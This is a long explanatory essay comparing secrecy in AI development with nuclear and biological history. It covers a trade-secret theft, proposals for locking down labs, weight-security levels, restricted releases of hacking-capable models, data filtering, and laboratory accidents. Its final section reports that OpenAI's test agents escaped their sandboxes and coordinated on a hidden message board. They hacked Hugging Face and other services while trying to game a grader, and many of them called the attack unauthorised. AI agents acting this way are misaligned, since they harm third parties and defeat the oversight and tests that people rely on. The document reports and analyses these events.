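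On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He must also pay Google nearly $190,000. His fine was $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. The maximum sentence was ten years for each count, but the sentencing guidelines recommended no more than six months. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge went higher because he thought the guidelines understated how serious the theft was. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network in October and that he is appealing his conviction.

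The judge seems to have found the scheme both determined and inept. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" from his August ruling. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he called the scheme a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" at the sentencing.

### What the documents were worth

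Ding took more pages than the roughly 10,000 that Soviet spies sent from the Manhattan Project, although prosecutors claimed that only about 2,400 of his pages contained trade secrets. These described Google's own AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports how the two sides argued over their value. The prosecution's experts said the documents would let someone skip much of the work of designing an AI supercomputer, which had taken Google over ten years. The defence replied that Google had hardly treated them as secret. More than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue, some had no confidentiality notice, and some of the information was already in patents.

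The jury convicted Ding, but there is little sign that anyone benefited from the theft. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he sent the files to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them. His company had two full-time employees and one part-time employee. An earlier plan with Rongshu required a large number of Nvidia A100 or H100 chips, which American rules already barred from export to China. One investment firm rejected that project because the pitch left too many technical details unexplained.

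A recruiter had also passed on a Chinese company's warning that Google's systems were so specific to Google that its engineers might not adapt well elsewhere. A document about one part of such a system may be of little use to someone who lacks the rest. But the same files could have been worth much more to a large Chinese company with its own chips, network engineers and data centres.

### Knowledge that leaves with an employee

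In August 2022 the chairman of Rongshu asked Ding to tell his staff about Google's internal library, and asked whether any of it was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, "but knowledge is not, after one [leaves] the job".

American law lets people take their general skill and experience to a new employer, but trade secrets stay protected even when they are only memorized. An engineer who has spent three years at Google learning which ways of connecting chips fail will find it hard to separate general experience from Google's trade secrets.

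Prosecutors made the distinction by pointing to files in an earlier case. Anthony Levandowski left Google's self-driving car project in 2016 and founded a company that Uber soon bought. He pleaded guilty to taking a trade secret "on his way out the door", as prosecutors put it, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The judge called it the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. President Trump pardoned Levandowski before he served any of his sentence.

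AI companies have since made similar accusations against each other. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok model before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A month later xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets, which OpenAI denied. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the suit against OpenAI because the complaint described misconduct by former xAI employees but not by OpenAI. The judge allowed xAI to refile.

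Hiring someone is often a better way to get know-how than stealing papers. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* points out that spies have trouble passing on "research taste", the sense of which problems are worth working on, because people learn it over years of working with good researchers. A government could bring over the researchers themselves, but when some Soviet spies left the American project for Moscow, a lack of trust limited their usefulness. Companies don't face this problem when they hire a rival's engineers.

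### A workforce no larger than the Manhattan Project's

The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, which Ord puts at a thousandth of the American population. Most of them built or ran the plants, and an estimated 6,000 to 10,000 scientists worked on the project over its course. Scher's estimates for AI range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. He considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the people relevant to frontier research.

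The two groups of researchers are close enough in size that numbers alone would not make AI secrets much harder to keep, but their access to information differs far more. Many of Google's documents could be opened by more people than worked on the whole bomb project at its peak. The Army told most of its workers only what they needed for their own task, and many of the people operating the machines at Oak Ridge did not know they were enriching uranium.

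The Army also had far more control over its workforce than a company does. It could investigate people before they started, read their letters, and remove them on suspicion. Physicists who resigned from Los Alamos had no competing American bomb project to join, whereas an AI researcher in San Francisco can move to a rival across the city, and California courts generally do not enforce agreements that forbid this.

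AI researchers often hold shares in their employer, which gives them a reason to protect its secrets, but those who have sold their shares can afford to leave and start a competitor. AI companies also have business ties with their rivals. Google has invested in Anthropic and rents it the same kind of chip that Ding's documents described, so Anthropic can already legitimately see part of Google's technology.

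These controls did not keep Fuchs and Hall out of Los Alamos. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, the project needed scientists too badly to be choosy, several agencies shared responsibility for catching spies, and the project's leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight at home than about espionage. Excluding foreigners would have kept out Fuchs, but also Fermi and Bethe, and it would not have stopped Hall or Greenglass, who were born in New York.

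The bomb scientists stopped publishing because of the war, but AI researchers have mostly built their reputations on published papers, and many believe in sharing code on principle. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that this belief could motivate future leakers, much as communism motivated Fuchs. The other possible motives it gives are nationalism and money, which may matter more than in the 1940s because AI is a private business and the penalties are lower. Ding's ambitions and his sentence fit this, though he is only one case.

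### Ideas, code and weights

A thief can steal a good idea by remembering it, without copying anything. Ord's history suggests that a project's key ideas might leak within about two months to two years. Moscow had a summary of the MAUD report within months, but did not learn about the plutonium route until March 1943, about two years after American chemists had isolated plutonium. These were wartime military secrets, so an AI company with ordinary office security should probably not expect to keep its ideas secret for longer.

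The difference between two months and two years matters a great deal. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude each year, or a factor of 3.2. Suppose a rival discovers nothing itself and obtains every new method t years late. The leader then needs less computing than the rival by a factor of

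10^(0.5t)

A delay of two months gives an advantage of only a factor of 1.2, which a rival could offset by buying a fifth more chips, while a delay of two years gives a factor of 10. But the rival will usually discover some methods itself, and for those the delay cannot be longer than the discovery would take. If the rival would have found a method in four months, perfect security preserves an advantage of about 1.5.

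If the leader is ahead mainly because it has more computing power, instructions for assembling that computing power become more valuable than ideas about algorithms. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* lists such instructions, along with ways of choosing and processing data, among the kinds of knowledge that spies might still transfer to great effect. Ding's documents covered the assembly of computing power. Such engineering knowledge takes thousands of pages because it consists largely of details, and a thief would still have to buy the chips.

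Code falls between an idea and a finished model. It saves a competent team from writing its own, and it records many small decisions too minor to put in a paper. It usually does not record why the programmers made those decisions, so a thief may struggle to fix problems or train a larger model.

Stolen weights work immediately on suitable hardware, but they become outdated. Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4 in 2024 would not have helped China much without the recipe for making it. He worried far more about the theft of a model that could do AI research. A government with enough chips could run many copies of such a model and have them search for new methods. The weights would then supply some of the skill that a thief cannot get from documents, and it would no longer be safe to assume that a stolen model soon falls behind.

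### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the laboratories

Aschenbrenner argued that American AI companies were no more secure than a random start-up and were practically giving their secrets to China. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or limits on what each person could see, and that researchers talked about their work at parties. He wanted companies to protect algorithmic secrets immediately, because researchers were making the important discoveries years before the models that would use them.

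For the longer term he proposed treating the laboratories like secret military projects. Their data centres would have no connection to outside networks and would be guarded like the most secure military bases. Researchers would need security clearances and would work in rooms built for classified material, under constant monitoring and with "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". Several people would have to approve any code before it ran. He thought this would require government involvement. A security expert had told him that if China made stealing the weights of a very advanced model its top priority, it could probably succeed even against an all-out effort by companies to protect them.

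His best evidence that companies can keep ideas secret comes from quantitative trading firms. Employees told him they could destroy their firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour, yet these firms keep their advantage. He also thought only dozens of people at a laboratory needed the details of any one breakthrough. The comparison is encouraging, but trading firms commonly pay departing staff to stay out of the industry for months, which California law makes difficult, and they don't sell a product that shows customers what their methods can do.

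Aschenbrenner predicted that without better security, key breakthroughs would leak to China within one or two years, and he expected some of them to come from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek published a reinforcement learning method seven months later, so he was right about which kind of idea would matter and how soon a Chinese company would have it. But DeepSeek seems to have worked out most of the method itself, so tighter security at OpenAI would probably not have delayed it much. He also expected the leading American companies to pull years ahead of open-weight developers, which has not happened. Nobody outside these companies knows how many other ideas have leaked.

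He also answered the complaint that security slows research. A single company may lose to its competitors if security makes it 10 per cent slower, he argued, but the country does better if every company accepts the slowdown, because progress at 90 per cent of the speed is worth more than an advantage that rivals instantly steal. This is persuasive if rivals depend on theft, but less so if they can find most ideas themselves within a few months. A laboratory that works at 90 per cent of its former speed loses about 3.6 months of progress in three years, nearly as much as the four-month lead that frontier models have recently had over open-weight ones.

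### What a lockdown would cost

The first harm from clearance rules would be the loss of researchers. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found that in 2022 about 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, compared with 37 per cent in the United States. Rules that kept out most of the researchers with Chinese degrees would do more damage than many thefts, and some of those researchers would presumably go to work for Chinese companies. The United States has already had some experience of broad suspicion under its China Initiative, which included a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin. The Biden administration ended it in 2022 after criticism from rights groups.

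Vetting would also catch fewer spies than people might expect for what it costs. Fuchs, for example, passed several security reviews. The CIA and the National Security Agency require all their staff to take polygraph tests, but Scher notes that scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that a project with a comfortable lead has time to work on safety, and that spying shortens the lead and makes rivals more hostile to each other. But guarding against spying can also reduce safety, because secrecy can make AI systems harder to understand and strict countermeasures may drive scientists away from the most conscientious projects.

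Dividing up knowledge can itself be dangerous. Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos, recalled in *Los Alamos from Below* that a colleague visited Oak Ridge and found workers storing enriched uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction, because nobody had told them what the material could do. The Army let Feynman explain the physics only after he warned that Los Alamos would not otherwise take responsibility for the plant's safety. An AI safety team that isn't allowed to know how colleagues trained a model could have the same problem.

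Some of these drawbacks depend on what a company keeps secret. Outsiders can test a model through ordinary paid access without seeing its weights or training code, as the researchers who recovered hidden reasoning in July 2026 did. Studying how the training produced a fault requires much more access. A company could also publish its safety methods and keep secret its methods for making models more capable, but the two overlap, and someone would have to decide which group each paper belongs in.

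### RAND's security levels and the protection of weights

It is easier to lock up weights than ideas, because weights are a large file that few employees ever need to copy. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND identified 38 ways to steal them, from bribing staff to breaking into the building, and defined five levels of security by the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
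|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading states' routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations |

Google DeepMind used a similar scale, from 0 to 4, and Aschenbrenner reported in 2024 that it rated itself at level 0. He thought its security might be the best of any AI laboratory.

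Companies have strengthened their security since then. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including a rule that a second person must approve access to the model's weights. It did not claim that these controls would stop the most capable states. In 2026 outsiders still had to rely mainly on companies' own descriptions of their security, because publishing every detail would help attackers.

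Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold its model weights. If a company capped the flow at one megabyte per second, a thief would need nearly eight days to copy a 671-gigabyte model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which gives security staff time to notice. At that rate, the thief could still copy a two-page description of a new training method in under a second.

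## Giving defenders a dangerous model first

A company can keep a model's weights private and still let chosen outsiders use the model on the company's computers. In April 2026 Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to sell it to the public. About 50 organisations got access first, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. In September, OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities in much the same way.

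### How much a defender needs to know

An engineer designing a fallout shelter needs to know how much radiation will reach the roof and how quickly it will fade, but not how the bomb's explosives compress the plutonium. In 1950 the American government published *The Effects of Atomic Weapons*, a handbook on blast, heat and radiation. It kept bomb designs secret, which did very little harm to civil defence.

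The line is less clear in biology. A vaccine maker has to know a lot about a pathogen, but the people who watch for outbreaks may need only a list of warning signs. According to Lewis and colleagues, each mutation in Fouchier's bird flu had already appeared in wild viruses, though never all in the same strain. They consider it largely unresolved whether the value of the list of mutations to health officials justified publishing it.

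Researchers who might create a hazard by accident need a warning, as well as defenders. The Australian government favoured publishing the mousepox result partly because another laboratory might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising how dangerous it would be. That laboratory would need to know the result, but not the method. Defenders also gain less from knowledge they can't turn into a remedy. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which still has no vaccine.

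To repair a flaw, a programmer has to know where it is and how it goes wrong, which is most of what an attacker wants to know. The repair also reveals the flaw, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program, as Soviet readers did with the two versions of the Smyth Report. Anyone who hasn't installed the update is then in more danger than before. Security researchers therefore usually keep a flaw private for 90 days after they discover it or, if a patch comes out sooner, for about 45 days after its release.

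### Who received Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, named eleven partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model, to look for flaws in their own programs and in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the free usage ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens they sent the model and $125 per million it wrote.

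On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, and a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic did not name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among the recipients, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

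A week later Anthropic offered the partners an upgrade, Mythos 5, and released Claude Fable 5 to the general public. Fable 5 belongs to the same class of models but blocks some risky requests about hacking and biology, which go to a weaker model instead. On 2 June the company had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. The partners had had exclusive access to this class of model for nine weeks, and they still had the less restricted version.

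### What the model could do

The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against a company's network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 runs and averaged 22 steps per run. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

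In May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 runs, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The improvement over Anthropic's April result of 3 in 10 was probably real, because the newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before. The difference between three and six alone could easily be due to chance with so few runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 runs.

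The simulated network was an easy target. The model started with access to it, nobody was defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Outside researchers disagree about how exceptional the model was. An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit, a working way to use it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of building exploits, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months). Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Organisations found many more flaws that spring, but they also spent far more money searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones.

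The best evidence for this comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The programmers who maintain it had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then produced five reports, and only one described a real vulnerability, which was not serious.

### Thousands of flaws and 629 patches

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software, according to the first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The update gave no total for how many they had repaired. Anthropic has published much fuller figures for open-source software, which it scans itself. Six outside security firms check a sample of what its models find, and Anthropic or the firms then report the flaws to the maintainers. The May counts of reports and patches survive in a message to the security mailing list run by Openwall (2026), and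 Anthropic (2026) published the November figures:

| Open-source software, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patches as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

Between these dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month, while maintainers patched about 100. The number of reports without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if no new reports arrived.

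These figures probably make the backlog look worse than it is. Well over half of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without an independent check, so some are false alarms. Maintainers also decide that some real flaws aren't worth fixing, and Anthropic may miss patches released without an announcement. But even after a patch is released, users aren't protected until they install it.

Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. In May, Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That figure was probably too low, because the project was only weeks old and the slowest repairs could not yet have been included.

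Companies with paid staff repaired their own code much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses using Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable but generally available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A company can assign an engineer to a flaw the day it turns up, whereas an outsider who finds one in a volunteer's project has to write a convincing report and wait for a fix.

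### Checking claims about secret flaws

Anthropic can't safely publish the details of an unrepaired flaw, so it publishes a hash, a short code calculated from those details. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the flaw, but once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that Anthropic had them when it published the hash. Gregory Breit offered physicists a similar assurance in 1940, when he promised to publish their withheld papers with the original dates.

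A hash doesn't prove that a flaw is real or serious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that the company was asking people to trust it and rejected the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's totals with its detailed list about five months into the project. The company's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but the list showed only 202.

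Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also found that Claude had exaggerated how serious the flaws were. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. The maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them, so somebody else had found those independently.

The growing list of unrepaired flaws is an information hazard too. A thief who copied it would have thousands of possible targets without needing the model.

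### How OpenAI restricted Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* quotes OpenAI's definition of this label. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that could not meet stricter security rules.

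On 1 September Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The company released it within days (Fadilpašić, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, 2026), but only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking functions. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name the organisations. OpenAI planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, the broader level of its programme for security professionals.

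Levels of access can differ greatly. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, the generation before Astra. The specialised version answered 95 per cent of requests for advanced hacking work, while the ordinary version answered 1.5 per cent. The version for members of Daybreak Blue could help them analyse malicious software or respond to a break-in, but it answered only 2 per cent of the advanced hacking requests.

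### The race between repair and spread

A head start helps defenders only if repairs reach users before attackers have a similar model. In other words,

discovery + checking + repair + installation < lead

where each term is a number of days and discovery is the time from the start of the project until someone finds the flaw. The best open-weight models have recently trailed the leaders by four to seven months on hacking tasks, so the deadline falls around day 122 or day 213.

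Suppose checking and reporting a flaw takes 30 days and users take 60 days to install a patch. Both numbers are guesses. The repair takes either 14 days, Anthropic's average in May, or 90 days, the usual period of secrecy.

| Flaw | Reported | Patched | Installed | Four-month lead | Seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found on day 0, quick repair | Day 30 | Day 44 | Day 104 | In time | In time |
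| Found on day 0, slow repair | Day 30 | Day 120 | Day 180 | 58 days late | In time |
| Found on day 90, quick repair | Day 120 | Day 134 | Day 194 | 72 days late | In time |
| Found on day 90, slow repair | Day 120 | Day 210 | Day 270 | 148 days late | 57 days late |

With a four-month lead, defenders can protect users only from flaws that they find early and repair quickly. Installing patches a month sooner could help them as much as keeping the model secret for another month, and faster installation does not depend on what rival developers do.

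The four months from 7 April ended on 7 August, and the seven months end on 7 November. By 2 November, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. If an open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview arrives on schedule, most of those flaws will probably still be unpatched.

The lead could be longer. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. But GPT-5.5 had already matched the April version on the 32-step attack by May. OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 on its own machines with safeguards, which was less dangerous than an open release, but attackers needed only one developer's safeguards to fail.

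Repairing 500 flaws also helps much less if a program contains 5,000 more that the next model can easily find. But after curl had been through several rounds of AI checking, one of the best models of its time found only one minor vulnerability in it, so defenders may be able to remove most of the flaws that a given generation of models can find. They would then have to do it again for the next generation.

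### Who chooses the defenders

Virologists struggled in 2012 to decide who should receive the bird flu methods. AI companies have an easier job in one respect, because they can close a customer's account, whereas nobody can take back a document they have shared. The companies still have to choose their customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

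The choice of partners affects competition as well as safety. A security firm with the best model can sell better products than one without it, and the AI companies make money from the firms they admit. OpenAI regards defensive security as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune. Neither company necessarily chose badly, and Apple and Microsoft would be on almost any sensible list. But because most of the later names are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a lucrative customer had an advantage over a hospital with little money.

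Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. In June about 200 organisations had them, at most one in a thousand of those expected to need them. The rest still benefit when one of those 200 repairs widely used software. Someone who updates Firefox gets Mozilla's 271 repairs without knowing that Mythos Preview exists. A small clinic whose records system came from a local contractor gets no such help, and it probably has nobody to install patches promptly.

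Safeguards can also stop defenders from using AI models in an emergency. A security specialist at Illumio told ITPro that after the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the company's own responders could not use frontier models. He thought Daybreak Blue would fix this.

A government can cut off all defenders' access to a model at once. Red Hot Cyber reported that on 12 June Anthropic suspended access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all Glasswing partners because of American export controls, which lasted until the end of the month. A bank or power company that had planned its repairs around these models had to stop or use a weaker one.

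Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects. Meanwhile, the company has made access wider and cheaper. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a fund of $35 million in free usage for organisations that help open-source maintainers, partly to patch existing flaws. On 6 October Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access that any qualifying security professional can apply to. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, prices for that later model start at $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the original prices for Mythos Preview.

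### Can a developer remove the dangerous part?

If a developer could remove a model's dangerous knowledge and leave the rest, nobody would need to choose which defenders receive the model first. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on text filtered to remove documents about dangerous biology. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, then a small language model to select which of those to remove. The filtering took less than one per cent of the computing used for training.

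The filtered models had much less knowledge of biological threats, but did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore this knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about such threats. The models were still resistant to relearning it after 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few dozen. This durability is a considerable advantage for an open-weight model, which anyone can retrain.

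But a filtered model could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt or let the model search for it, so an attacker who already has the right papers can get help understanding them. The models were also about a hundredth the size of DeepSeek-V3, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. The study measured knowledge with test questions, and the trial with 153 novices showed that these can be a poor guide to how much a model would help someone in a laboratory.

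Vaccine researchers would also lose the knowledge filtered out of the training text. A developer could train a second model on the complete text and offer it only to them, but the developer would then have to decide who counts as a vaccine researcher.

Filtering training data is much less promising as a safeguard against hacking. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking abilities to its skill at programming and reasoning. Even if a developer deleted every security manual from the training data, a model that understood code well enough would still notice when a program did something its author had not intended. Deleting the code as well would make the model far less useful to the programmers who pay for it.

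Even the ability to build exploits is useful for defence. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms partly because it could test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. Fewer false alarms leave overloaded maintainers more time for repairs.

Companies therefore try to block dangerous requests while leaving the ability in the model. Anthropic made Fable 5's filters cautious at launch, knowing they would also catch some legitimate security work. A maintainer who wants proof that a flaw in her own program can be exploited has to make much the same request as an attacker would, and the model can't identify the sender.

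## Research that endangers the people doing it: laboratory accidents and AI test incidents

Anthropic and OpenAI limited access to their best hacking models to keep criminals and hostile states from using them. But in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computer systems without any attacker directing them. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running programs and acting on the results. Nuclear and biological research has also caused accidents since the 1940s. Withholding the results could not have prevented those accidents, because the harm came before publication.

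### Two deaths at Los Alamos

On the night of 21 August 1945, the physicist Harry Daghlian was stacking heavy bricks around a ball of plutonium at Los Alamos. The bricks reflected escaping neutrons back into the ball, and he wanted to see how close this would bring it to a chain reaction. He dropped a brick on top, causing a burst of radiation that killed him 25 days later. Newspapers reported that he had died of burns.

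The following May, Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same plutonium ball. He was using a screwdriver to hold a metal shell slightly open above it when the screwdriver slipped. He died nine days later, while the seven other people in the room survived. Slotin knew exactly how Daghlian had died, and Fermi had reportedly warned him that he would be dead within a year if he carried on like this, so more information would not have saved him. Los Alamos made the experiments safer by moving people away from them, replacing hand operation with remote control from about a quarter of a mile away.

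### The calculation about the atmosphere

Some physicists had already worried about a far larger accident. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller noticed that a bomb would produce higher temperatures than any before on Earth. In theory, this could start a fusion reaction in the air or the sea that would spread around the world. Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to take that chance. After further calculations, the group concluded that the danger had appeared only because Teller's assumptions were so cautious.

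The physicists were right, but Ord points out that wartime secrecy ruled out any external review. They also had a motive to reach a reassuring answer, since their country wanted the bomb. Los Alamos produced a fuller written analysis in 1946, a year after the first test, and it stayed secret until the 1970s. The German project, also deciding alone about a risk to everyone, had a similar worry. According to Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, Werner Heisenberg gave no final answer when Speer asked whether a chain reaction could certainly be kept under control.

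Ord doubts that the calculation was reliable enough for such a decision, because of Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test. Los Alamos predicted a yield of 5 megatons and got three times as much, because much of the energy came from a form of lithium that it had expected to contribute nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The two calculations were quite different, so we can't infer from Bravo how likely a mistake was in 1942. But it shows that the same laboratory could be badly wrong after years of work. Ord suggests that the wartime project could have appointed one team to argue against going ahead and another to repeat the analysis independently. Neither step would have required telling outsiders about the bomb.

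### Smallpox, anthrax and an old influenza virus

In August 1978, less than a year after the last natural case of smallpox, a medical photographer called Janet Parker caught the disease at the University of Birmingham. She worked above a laboratory that studied the virus. Parker died in September. Her mother caught smallpox and survived, and Henry Bedson, who ran the laboratory, took his own life. An official inquiry judged that the virus had probably travelled through a service duct, but a court later acquitted the university of breaking safety law, and the route remains uncertain. The inquiry also found that Bedson had misled the WHO by reporting that his smallpox work was declining, when he was hurrying to finish as much as possible before the laboratory had to stop.

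The Soviet Union hid much more about an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. A former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme later said that workers had removed a clogged filter and failed to replace it. The government blamed infected meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Matthew Meselson, an American biologist, found the meat story plausible in the 1980s. After President Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992, Meselson's team went to the city, mapped where the victims had been, and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

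The origin of the 1977 influenza pandemic is still disputed. That year an H1N1 virus spread around the world from China and the Soviet Union, causing perhaps 700,000 deaths by a common but rough estimate. The virus had probably been stored in a freezer, because it was almost identical to strains from around 1950 and would have changed far more if it had been infecting people for another 27 years. Some researchers suspect a laboratory accident, while others suspect a vaccine trial, partly because a Chinese virologist told an American colleague that researchers had exposed several thousand military recruits to live virus. No government has released records that would settle the question.

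### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. The agents were supposed to work separately in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that in this case had no internet access. OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have because it wanted to know what the models could do without them.

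OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an agent first wrote a note to others on 12 May, during training. In late May an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a security incident in early July did not know about the message board. Their repairs to the affected system happened to erase the board. They then restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had created a new board.

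OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and most of the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

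The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 (22 per cent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents had soon found a way to produce the hidden codes without doing the tasks, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic grader to check how they had got the codes. They hoped to find clues about the grader at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

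Many agents joined the attack even though they described it in their reasoning as unauthorised. Of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, over 90 per cent took part. A few refused, and some tried to stop others from moving private data.

The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging system. Some copied private test data into a public dataset. Others gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its services. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

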